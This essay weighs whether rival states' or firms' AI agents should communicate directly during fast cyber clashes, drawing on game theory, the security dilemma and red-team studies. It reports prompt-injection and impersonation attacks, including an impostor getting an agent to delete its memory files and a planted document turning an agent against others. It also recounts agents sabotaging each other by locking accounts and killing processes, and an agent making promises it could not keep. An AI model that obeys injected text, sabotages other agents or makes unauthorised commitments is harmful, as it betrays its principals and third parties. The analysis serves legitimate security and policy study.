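# Should the AI agents of rival parties negotiate directly in fast incidents?

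## Fast incidents, rival agents and what a direct channel is

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions without a person approving each one. Companies and states use such agents to trade, set prices and defend computer networks, where they encounter the agents of other parties. Some of these encounters are hostile, or look hostile, and can develop in seconds, while the people responsible for the agents need minutes to find out what is happening. Rivals have faced a slower form of this problem before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link between their leaders in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages travelled too slowly for the atomic age (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Even a telephone may be too slow for clashes between machines. The question is therefore whether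 the agents themselves should have a direct link, and what they may say and promise over it.

An agent's principal is the state, firm or person that it acts for and that answers for its actions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, uses "principal" in much the same way but tends to keep "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems. Here "agent" also includes older machinery, such as a program that blocks an address after ten failed log-ins. A 2025 essay from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI contrasts earlier automated systems, which followed known rules and so were fairly predictable, with agents built on language models. The newer agents can handle looser goals over longer periods, but their workings are hard to observe, and the same input may not produce the same output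 twice. In a clash, then, neither side's engineers can predict from known rules what the other side's agent will do next, and they may not be sure about their own.

Escalation is a rise in the harm or scope of the actions that two sides take against each other. A fast incident is a clash in which the next harmful step can come before a responsible person can understand the situation and decide. Whether an incident is fast therefore depends on who has to decide. A ten-minute exchange is slow if the officer at the console has the authority to act, but fast if the officer has to wake a minister first.

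### A scan that looks like an attack

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have an agent that defends government networks. One night A's agent finds an intruder's software on a ministry server. The traffic leads back to a network in B that also serves B's electricity grid. To learn how far the intruder has spread, A's agent scans that network by sending short probes to thousands of machines and recording which ones answer and what software they run. An attacker choosing a target would send the same probes. B's agent is allowed, without asking anyone, to cut the links over which suspicious traffic arrives and disable the machines that send it. A's agent has similar powers. An agent's authority limit is the set of things it may say, promise or do without asking a person, and both limits here are broad.

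The incident then runs on two clocks. The times below are illustrative.

| Time since first probe | The agents | The duty officers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A's agent scans B's grid network for the intruder's software | See nothing unusual |
| 4 seconds | B's agent classes the scan as preparation for an attack and cuts the links | See nothing unusual |
| 10 seconds | A's agent loses its view beyond the cut, treats the loss as the opening of an attack, and disables the machines in B that made the cut | First alerts appear |
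| 25 seconds | B's agent strikes back at A's scanning servers, which also carry hospital traffic | Open the alerts |
| 3 minutes | Both agents have reached their authority limits | Know that there is a clash, but not who began it |
| 10 minutes | Wait for orders | Have pieced together the sequence and call their superiors |
| 25 minutes | Wait for orders | First call between the two governments |

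By the time anyone in A can explain the scan to anyone in B, a hospital has lost its connection.

Real figures give the left-hand clock some support. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a security firm's yearly report, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into break-ins. In a minority of those cases, one group of attackers breaks in and passes its access to another. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This shows how little time a defender may have, but because it covers attackers who cooperate, it does not establish how quickly two states' agents would attack each other.

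That pace is also why a state would give its agent such powers at all. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, argue that defences designed for attacks at human speed increasingly face attacks at machine speed, and that attackers could gain the advantage if defenders don't automate as well. As early as 2014, SecurityWeek reported on MonsterMind, a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was developing to detect foreign cyberattacks and respond to them by itself. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who disclosed it, objected that attackers often route their traffic through innocent third countries. A machine that strikes back at the apparent source may therefore hit the wrong state. In the running example, too, the intruder on A's server may not have come from B.

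### The security dilemma

The trouble has a deeper cause than a crude mistake by B's agent. Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety look like threats to the other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet was a threat to every state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off, whatever Britain intended. Two sides can therefore arm against each other even if both only want to be left alone.

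Jervis also explains why the dilemma is worse in some cases than in others. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of danger. A state that a first blow could ruin has to act early. In the running example, B has set up its agent to behave like the second state, so it cuts and strikes as though a few seconds' delay would lose the grid. If B could run its grid by hand for an hour, the agent could watch the scan for a while before acting. Part of the remedy for fast incidents may therefore be to make systems better able to withstand an attack, which doesn't depend on communication.

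Computer networks make intentions especially hard to read. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that a state which wants even the option of a cyberattack must enter the target network well beforehand to study it, and that states also break into each other's networks for purely defensive reasons. The side that discovers an intruder can't tell which purpose it has, and access gained for defence would also serve for an attack. In one of Buchanan's cases, drawn from the Snowden documents, the NSA traced a group of Chinese hackers to the computers they worked from, broke into five of them, and learned the group's future targets and tools. The intelligence went to the defenders of American networks. If the Chinese operators had found the NSA inside their machines, they would have had little reason to regard the intrusion as defensive. The scan in the running example is milder, since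 A's agent only probes B's machines without entering them.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, an account of crisis games that the Washington think tank ran in 2023, gives a reason to doubt that an automated system would jump to the worst conclusion. Players in the games wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors towards a rival, but worried that the rival's automated warning systems would misread the move. CSIS replies that such systems learn from past patterns. Extra surveillance is common and war is rare, so a system trained on the record should treat surveillance as the more likely explanation. This argument is reasonable for wars but applies poorly to networks, where break-ins happen every day. It also addresses only the system's estimate of how likely an attack is. An agent that gives an attack a low probability may still cut the link if doing so would cause far less harm than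 a successful attack.

### Four things that pass for communication

A direct channel is a link that lets the agents of rival principals exchange messages without a person relaying them. People who argue about such channels often have different things in mind, and four of these should be kept separate because someone could sensibly allow one and forbid another.

The agents can react to each other's visible actions without any channel. B's agent cuts one link out of twenty and waits. A's agent notices the cut and halts the scan, and B's agent then restores the link. The two have adjusted to each other without exchanging a message, which is known as tacit coordination. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pricing experiment with Anthropic's own Claude models, in which agents with no private link matched one another's prices to the penny by using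 a public list of offers. Rival agents can therefore coordinate even when they are kept from talking. But actions are easy to misread. A cut link can mean "stop that" or "here we come", and the table shows what happens when one agent intends the first and the other acts on the second.

A status message replaces the guess with a fixed meaning. The two governments agree beforehand on a short list of messages, perhaps "this is a search for an intruder", "this was a fault" and "we are stopping", and the agents may send only these. Ruhl describes the human version, in which an American drone malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. In the running example, A's agent would send its notice along with the first probe, and B's agent would have information to weigh against its suspicion in the four seconds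 before it cuts the links.

Such notices are cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and isn't bound by them, and a real attacker would send them too. The receiver can check some of them much better than others. If A's agent announces that it is stopping, B's agent can see within a second whether the probes have stopped, but it can't observe anything that would confirm that the scan was a fault. Even when a message is honest, both agents have to tie its words to the same actions, as Hammond and colleagues point out. "We are stopping" could refer to one scan or to everything that A has running inside B's networks.

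Bargaining begins when the agents can propose terms. A's agent offers to leave the grid alone if B's agent restores the links and hands over the log of the suspect server. B's agent first asks for the name of the intruder's software. B may well want the intruder out as much as A does, so bargaining could end the incident, which a list of stock phrases could not. But each offer reveals something about what the sender knows and fears, and an agent may give away a log that its principal would never have released. Rivals may also gain by lying, whereas Hammond and colleagues note that when agents want exactly the same thing, none gains by lying, so one can announce its plan and the others follow.

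Commitments go further again. A commitment is a promise that the sender cannot break, or cannot break without harming itself. It matters a great deal whom the promise binds. A's agent might lock its own scanner for ten minutes in a way that B's agent can verify, which would bind only the agent. Or it might promise that A will not probe B's grid for the next thirty days, which would bind the state, including its other agencies, its officers and perhaps a minister who has not yet heard of the incident. Governments find such promises hard to make even in person. Jervis observes that even sincere leaders cannot tie their successors to the same course. An agent that can bind itself to keep a truce (an agreement to stop acting against the other agent, for a time or for good) can in principle also bind itself to carry out a threat.

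### Rivals, and agents that merely get in each other's way

Much of the evidence on clashing agents comes from agents that were never rivals. Even systems with the same owner can clash, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns of such conflict between autonomous platforms within the American armed forces. The most vivid case is Anthropic's experiment on incompatible goals, in which researchers set three copies of one Claude model to work on the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. They soon took the interference for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another, locking accounts and killing each other's processes. In some runs they then worked out that they had conflicting orders, left messages, apologised and agreed on a truce. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended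 in such a truce.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals. When agents with the same goals fail to coordinate, that is miscoordination, and when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, that is conflict. By that definition the three copies were in conflict, as A's and B's agents are. But a truce between the copies was different because they had one principal. They could ask for a human with authority over all of them, nobody had sent any of them to deceive the others, and no outside party stood to lose when one gave way. A and B share no superior, and either might profit from a false truce.

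The fighting probably carries over to rivals better than the peacemaking does. An agent that mistakes a colleague for an enemy is unlikely to be more charitable towards a real enemy's agent, whereas a truce between copies of one model with one owner is about as easy as a truce can be. The experiment was also slower than the running example. Each run lasted four hours, and many of the disputes lasted long enough for someone watching to step in.

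### Three positions

One view is that the agents should have a channel and some authority to negotiate over it, because nobody else can act in time and a single message could clear up a misreading before it grows. The opposite view is that rival agents should have no channel, because each side could use it to deceive or manipulate the other's agent, and the agents could use it to make deals that their principals do not want.

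The remaining position is to stop the machines and let people negotiate. It relies on circuit breakers, which halt automated activity when it crosses a set threshold, and hotlines, which are standing links between responsible people on both sides. Examples include Ruhl's proposal, the measures CNAS (2021) explores for sharing information and giving notice about military AI, and the Autonomous Incidents Agreement in Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, modeled on the rules the American and Soviet navies adopted in the 1970s for chance meetings at sea. Ruhl acknowledges that the two governments may have only minutes. In the running example the harm occurs within half a minute, so a hotline would help only if something had already stopped the agents.

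The choice between these positions turns on a handful of disputed questions:

- Does silence between machines cause the spirals, or would agents that react this fast spiral even if they could talk? The stock-market crash of May 2010, in which trading programs drove one another on, is the usual test case.
- Do language-model agents attack less when they have a channel, or do they use it to threaten and mislead?
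- When agents clash inside real computer networks, how quickly does the harm spread, and how often do they stop of their own accord?
- Can an agent tell a true message from a false one when the sender's principal would gain from the lie?
- Would the agents slide into collusion, that is, coordination that serves them or their principals at the expense of others?
- Can people set the authority limits in advance and check afterwards what the agents said, without slowing the channel until it is useless?
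- Can both sides pause at once, or does whichever stops first lay itself open?

The answers may well differ for a status message and for a treaty.

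## The case for letting the agents negotiate

The argument for a channel between the agents has four premises. Some clashes between automated systems begin because one side misreads what the other is doing. The other side has information that would correct the mistake. People can't pass that information across in time, but the agents can. If these premises are all true, keeping the agents silent means accepting some damage that neither principal wanted. A broader version would also let the agents make deals, because some clashes involve a real conflict of interest that no explanation would remove.

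### Misreadings, and who has time to correct them

Misreadings are easy to document. Earlier in 2026 the US military nearly seized a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report suggested that it was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Kahn's *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline* (2026) reports that an AI model combining secret intelligence with public data had "hallucinated" this conclusion, and that the error was discovered only after aircraft carrying armed personnel had taken off. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to an analyst, so it is unclear how far the AI was at fault. AI was not involved in September 1983, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles, an incident recounted in Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers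 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, declared a false alarm although procedure required him to report an attack.

In both cases people caught the error before anyone was hurt. The argument for a channel depends on a claim that is harder to show, that some misreadings will do damage before anyone can investigate them. The 22-second hand-offs reported in *M-Trends 2026* make this plausible for computer networks. For conflict more generally, the evidence is mostly forecasts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates a rise in the pace of escalation as "somewhat likely" in the near term and "likely" later, as AI systems begin to outpace diplomacy. It also forecasts that AI-generated disinformation will make crises harder to calm, but that AI-enabled communication and early-warning tools could offset or even reverse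 this if they arrive in time.

The claim that people are too slow also applies only to actions that an agent starts by itself. If A's officers had planned the scan of B's grid network the day before, they could have told B's officers by telephone.

When A's agent does start the scan by itself, only that agent has access to the reason from the first second, while the duty officers have to reconstruct it from alerts. Hammond and colleagues suggest more broadly that AI systems could be less prone than people to the errors of judgement that make conflicts worse, because they can quickly take in a lot of information, consider many possible outcomes and estimate uncertainty. They limit this claim to systems that are "suitably robust", which current agents may not be.

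### Why rivals fight when both would prefer a deal

Even a fast and honest agent would be of little use if the two sides had nothing to agree on. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives a general reason to think they usually have something. War harms both sides, so both would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence the war would produce. In one of Fearon's examples, two states contest $100 and fighting costs each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning the whole sum and both know it, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

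Fearon thinks rational states can still miss such a deal for two main reasons. He also considers a third, that some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided, but he finds it less convincing because states can usually compensate the loser with something else.

The information problem arises when each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them. If both states in the example are sure of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know and agree on an estimate, but each can get a better bargain by appearing stronger than it is. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German leaders discounted the warning because they knew that Russia would want to sound resolute whether or not it meant to fight.

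Sometimes the information would lose its value once the other side had it. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russian estimate by praising its own army, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled the plan. Agents that defend networks would face the same difficulty, because if A's agent names the flaw it would use to prove it could shut down B's grid, B's agent will repair the flaw.

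Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. Both sides may know everything relevant and still fail to agree, because one of them would gain by breaking the agreement later. In 1914, Germany and Austria feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have liked to promise never to use that power to threaten Austria's position in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise once it was strong.

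A channel helps most when the receiver lacks a fact and the sender has no reason to lie. It helps much less when the sender would gain by lying. Fearon shows that if a speaker loses nothing by making an announcement, and the listener would demand less after hearing one announcement than another, the speaker will always choose the one that brings the smaller demand. The listener therefore learns nothing from it, and the risk of war does not change. Words alone do nothing to solve a commitment problem, though a channel could carry promises that something else makes binding.

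Fearon's account assumes perfectly rational states, and B's agent, which has four seconds to classify a burst of traffic, is not perfectly rational. This probably helps the case for a channel, because honest confusion is the kind of problem that an honest message can most easily clear up. Fearon allows that people with the same facts may disagree because the world is too complex for them, and he suspects that this explains more disagreements about relative strength than secret information does. If secrets were the main cause, leaders should lower their estimate of their own chances when a rival refuses to back down, and he knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis.

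The argument for deals, rather than just notices, also draws on Fearon. If both sides would gain from a settlement, the agents need the authority to reach one. For example, A might limit its scan to a few machines while B searches the rest and reports what it finds. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could help resolve conflicts by searching more possible settlements than people would and by monitoring the resulting agreements. But *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that intelligence doesn't guarantee skill at bargaining. Two capable agents may still fail to agree because they have different ideas of what is fair, or because each has already committed to an uncompromising demand.

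### What one message is worth

A small calculation shows how a message can prevent a clash that neither side wants. Suppose A's agent and B's agent must each decide whether to hold or strike without seeing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs for A's agent, and the payoffs for B's agent are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B's agent holds | B's agent strikes |
|---|---|---|
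| A's agent holds | 4 | −6 |
| A's agent strikes | 3 | 0 |

Both agents do best when both hold. Striking a peaceful rival brings a payoff of 3, which is less than peace brings, so an agent has reason to strike only if it thinks the other might.

Let *q* be the chance, in the estimate of A's agent, that B's agent strikes. The expected payoffs are:

- Holding: 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q* = 4 − 10*q*
- Striking: 3(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 3 − 3*q*

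Holding is better when 4 − 10*q* is greater than 3 − 3*q*, that is, when *q* is below 1/7, or about 14 per cent. If A's agent puts the chance of a strike at 20 per cent, holding is worth 2 and striking 2.4, so it strikes even though it thinks B's agent will probably do nothing. A message from B's agent could change this decision without proving B's good intentions. If the message lowered the estimate to 10 per cent, holding would be worth 3 and striking 2.7, so A's agent would hold.

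Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Fearon remarks that it "would seem easily resolved by communication", and finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if coordination were their only problem. He also mentions a dispute about how dangerous the situation is. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought that two sides could end up attacking because each feared that the other feared a surprise attack, whereas the political scientist Robert Powell argued that rational adversaries would not. A channel would matter more if Schelling is right, or if the agents aren't very rational.

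The same arithmetic limits what a message can achieve. If A's agent puts the chance of a strike at 60 per cent and a message lowers it to 30, the agent still strikes, because both figures are far above the threshold. A clumsy message or a threat that raises the estimate from 10 to 20 per cent would make an agent strike when it would otherwise have held. Experiments with language-model agents can test which effect is more common.

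The threshold also depends on how much a side would lose by waiting. Suppose that B's strike would cost A only 1 instead of 6, because A has backup systems. Holding is then worth 4 − 5*q*, and is the better choice until *q* reaches one half. This example quantifies Jervis's point about states that can survive a surprise attack. Backup systems would lead A's agent to hold even at a suspicion of 40 per cent, whereas a message would have to be very persuasive to have the same effect at that level.

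### When striking first pays

Suppose the payoff for striking a rival that holds were 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the strike would give A lasting control of B's network. Striking would then be worth 5 − 5*q* and holding 4 − 10*q*. The difference is 1 + 5*q*, which is positive whatever *q* is, so A's agent would do better to strike even if it were certain that B's agent would hold. A completely convincing promise to hold from B's agent would only assure A's agent that it could strike safely. Since B's agent reasons in the same way, both strike and get 0, when both could have had 4 by holding.

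The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that cheap talk cannot produce cooperation here. The agents need a commitment device to make their promises binding. In the running example, if an agent forfeited 2 points whenever it struck a rival that was holding, its gain would fall from 5 back to 3. The threshold of 1/7 would return, and messages could again affect what the agents do.

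Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff to enforce a peace, neither can trust the other's promise to keep it. The problem gets worse as the advantage of attacking first grows. In the $100 example, suppose each state wins 75 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 25 per cent if it attacks second. Attacking first is then worth $75 less the $20 cost of fighting, or $55. Each state needs at least that much to keep the peace, and $100 isn't enough to give both $55. In general, no agreement can enforce itself if the gain in the chance of victory from attacking first, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the combined costs of fighting.

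Such extreme cases may be rare. Fearon points out that the leaders of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons that supposedly made a first strike so attractive. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of possible deals and so make other problems harder to solve. This suggests that a channel between agents could be useful even when striking first brings some advantage, provided that the two sides have also agreed on something that reduces that advantage.

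Repeated encounters can enforce restraint without any special device, because an agent that strikes now loses the benefits of holding later. Agents that defend neighbouring networks will probably meet many times. Suppose each agent holds until the other strikes, then strikes in every later encounter. An agent that strikes today gets 5 now and 0 in every later encounter, while an agent that holds gets 4 each time. If *d* is the chance of another encounter after each one, holding is worth 4/(1 − *d*) on average, which is at least 5 once *d* reaches one in five. If *d* is one half, holding is worth 8.

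If one strike ends cooperation for good, a single fault that resembles a strike would end it too, which makes a channel more useful. An agent that can explain the fault at once and offer to repair the damage might save the arrangement. Repeated dealings also make messages somewhat credible, even when lying carries no direct penalty. Fearon notes that his result about worthless announcements changes if the parties meet often enough, in similar enough circumstances, to build a reputation.

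Repetition does not help the gunslingers, however, because the one who trusts wrongly is dead and can't retaliate. The equivalent in networks is a strike that destroys the rival's ability to respond. Reputation also depends on the agents staying much the same. If A replaces its agent with a new model overnight, B's agent may learn little about the new model from its record of the old one.

Hammond and colleagues describe a more unusual reason to hold, which depends on the agents being alike. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to make the same choice. If the payoff for striking first is 5, an agent certain of this would hold, because holding would yield 4 and striking 0. It could also hold without being certain. If the chance of a matching choice is *r*, the expected payoff is 10*r* − 6 for holding and 5 − 5*r* for striking, so holding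 is better once *r* exceeds 11/15, about 73 per cent. Many theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Rival states may also run quite different models. A channel could help a little by letting the agents establish how similar they are, but each would have a reason to exaggerate the likeness.

### Who argues for agent-to-agent contact

Few people defend this whole case. Several groups of writers have argued for parts of it, and most of them want something narrower than negotiation between hostile agents.

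Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at a US national laboratory, come close to proposing that rival agents negotiate directly. They argue that states should establish "AI-compatible communication protocols between nations" before they deploy autonomous weapons, because diplomacy after an accident depends on explanations. When an AI weapon causes unintended harm, its owner may be unable to explain convincingly why it failed or to guarantee that it won't fail again. They also call for research on "cooperative AI between adversaries", including simulated negotiations among many parties, and suggest that AI models could take part in international networks of arms-control experts. But they don't describe a link over which the agents would settle a live clash. They also suggest that each state might sensibly insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons, which is hard to reconcile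 with giving the machines wide authority to negotiate.

Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems can help to solve problems of cooperation, write about machines talking to machines. Fearon spoke at the field's 2020 workshop, according to the reference list of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Hammond and colleagues say that agents with the same goal may need communication protocols in safety-critical settings, and that people could design these protocols or the agents could invent them. For agents whose goals conflict, they put their hopes in new forms of credible commitment and in letting agents inspect one another, but they acknowledge that many of the results are still theoretical. DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Agents for Conflict Resolution and Diplomacy* describes a US Air Force research project on agents that communicate to resolve disputes even when their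 goals differ. The project is basic research on how collaboration arises and contains no plan to connect American agents to those of an adversary.

Writers on diplomacy mostly want AI to advise human negotiators. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy describes systems that model bargaining scenarios and forecast the other side's position, but do not act "as autonomous negotiators". The panel in Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* also insisted that human authority stay central. In the Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy*, Gerald McMahon imagines officials rehearsing a negotiation against an AI imitation of the foreign leader they are about to meet. Better predictions might make relations calmer, but leaders might also start to behave erratically to make themselves harder to predict. Only one side uses the imitation, so the rivals' agents exchange no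 messages.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) proposes that, before a cyber operation, decision-makers could ask their own AI system how it would respond if it were the target, and expect the adversary's system to give similar advice. That might prevent some miscalculations without any contact between the two sides. It would also let a state go right up to the point at which the other side would escalate, which the paper calls treacherous. The paper advises even decision-makers who fear miscommunication most against giving AI models much authority, because others can manipulate the models.

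Proposals for handling military incidents involve contact between people. The 29 players in the CSIS crisis games, each with at least ten years in national security, wanted diplomats to pass clear messages to the human leaders on the other side. CSIS recommends that officials discuss how automation affects escalation before a crisis, and the agreement that Russia Matters describes is also between governments. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, in The Jerusalem Post, proposes, among other measures, a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI and a requirement that humans control consequential cyberattacks.

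Governments have not gone further than this. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced after meeting China's Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries would hold more talks about a hotline for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit between the two countries' presidents later that week ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments are still discussing whether their officials should have a hotline, and the announced plan does not include one between their agents.

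## The case against any channel between the agents

Opponents of a channel can accept that a message would sometimes prevent a clash. The link would be open all year to handle incidents that may last half a minute, and a hostile state could try to exploit it on any day. Opponents can also argue that agents might make promises no principal has authorised, that safety devices may breed overconfidence, and that messages give away secrets. Each argument has a reply, but the replies mostly support a much narrower channel than bargaining would need.

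### A way in for attackers

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, so a mail program can display the words "delete everything" without deleting anything. An agent built on a language model reads its principal's orders and a stranger's message as one stream of text, so the stranger can write something that the agent obeys as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a structural feature of these agents that engineers can't simply patch. If A and B had a free-text channel, B could send A's agent a polite explanation of the cut links that hides an instruction to stop recording intrusions.

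Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own virtual computers, email accounts, access to a chat server and permission to run commands. Each agent had a human owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents complied with most requests from people other than their owners, and refused mainly when a request looked openly suspicious. One researcher complained about a lost email, said time was short and asked for a list of recent messages. The agent handed over records of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher.

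Impersonation also worked under some conditions. A researcher changed a chat account's display name to that of an agent's owner. In the existing conversation, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's and refused to cooperate. In a new private conversation, it had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the name. It then followed the impostor's orders to delete the files that held its memory and instructions and to reassign administrative access. Someone who passed for A's command staff in this way could order A's agent to stop defending the ministry, and a third state that passed for B could send A's agent a threat.

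Two rival agents that kept the terms of a truce in a shared file would be open to a slower attack if either side could change the file unnoticed. In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for the chat server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which the agent was to behave in special ways. When reminded of the date, the agent tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also shared the document with another agent without being told to.

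Many other attacks failed. One agent dismissed more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. It also decoded a disguised instruction and refused to spread it. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also gave the agents far wider permissions than a careful ministry would.

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan gives a better idea of how often such attacks succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in the emails, code and web pages that 13 models were reading. An attack generally counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and hid this from its user. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per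 cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in step with attempts, with no sign of levelling off. The participants knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would, but each attack was a single message, so they couldn't adapt it to the agent's response as they could in a conversation.

Even the lowest of these rates is worrying if the attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But real attempts are not independent. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt when the model was operating a graphical interface. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99 per cent by the 24th. The measured rate was only 78.6 per cent by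 the 200th, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a narrow coding environment. The task an agent is doing when it receives hostile text seems to matter at least as much as the model it runs on.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark for these attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gives results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, which matters if an attacker manages to pass for the owner. More training doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training on more of these attacks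 left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated. Developers evidently don't consider the problem solved, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the Gray Swan competition up to August 2026 and describes a three-week bounty, sponsored by several AI laboratories, for attacks on agent products already in use.

None of these tests involved two agents negotiating. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) comes closest. It tested assistants built on seven models as they arranged travel, insurance or a house purchase with an outside company's agent that was secretly hostile. The hostile agent hid its requests in ordinary business. In one scripted attack, it proposed that the assistant cancel its client's medical appointments to make house-hunting less stressful. Attacks of this kind, aimed at unauthorised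 actions or choices against the client's wishes, succeeded in 2 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The models date from 2025, but the method would suit a state well, since a filter that looks for suspicious commands would find none.

The best reply is that the channel could carry only numbers, each standing for one of eight agreed status messages, instead of text. A's agent might send the number 3 with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of A's secret key can produce. On B's side, a small conventional program checks the signature, rejects anything except a number from 1 to 8, and looks up the meaning in a table that B wrote. B's language model sees only B's own text, so A cannot insert an instruction. The signature would also stop an impostor who had only copied a name. Shapira and colleagues attribute this kind of impersonation to agents accepting a displayed identity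 without cryptographic proof.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that free-form messages let agents handle tasks nobody foresaw, but also create threats that rigid protocols largely avoid, such as secret collusion. This argument is based on how the systems work, and none of the experiments above compared a fixed format with free text. Some risk would remain even with a fixed format. The checking program may have flaws, an attacker may steal the key, and a single field for "other remarks" would bring back the risks of free text.

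A ban would also leave much of the danger in place. Participants in the Gray Swan competition, who had no official channel to the agents they attacked, planted instructions in material the agents read while working. A's agent has to read logs, file names and software on machines that an intruder has already accessed, and the intruder can leave text there whether or not A and B have a link.

### Promises that nobody authorised

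If A's agent promised that A would leave B's grid alone for thirty days, A could probably disown the promise without much legal difficulty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 has no provision for machines, and it limits even which people can commit a state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so by virtue of their office. Anyone else normally needs a document that grants the power, unless the states have shown that they meant to do without one. If a person without authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards.

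A could not disown the damage as easily as the truce. States are responsible for what their ministries and armed forces do, even when officials exceed their orders, and A would struggle to argue that a ministry's software is an exception. B could therefore demand compensation for the scan but could not hold A to the truce that ended it.

A disowned promise can also do more harm than silence. Suppose B's agent restores the links because of the truce, and A's minister wakes up and cancels it. B is now more exposed than before, and its officers may conclude that the truce was a trick. Shapira and colleagues recorded a milder version. A researcher with a genuine complaint about privacy pressed one agent until it agreed to leave the chat server, which it had no technical means of doing. It stood by this promise for more than an hour, until its owner told it that the server belonged to the agent,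 and it answered, "Understood. I'll stay." The same agent announced over a dozen times that it had stopped responding, and kept responding. An agent may therefore break a promise without intending to deceive, because it cannot do what it promised.

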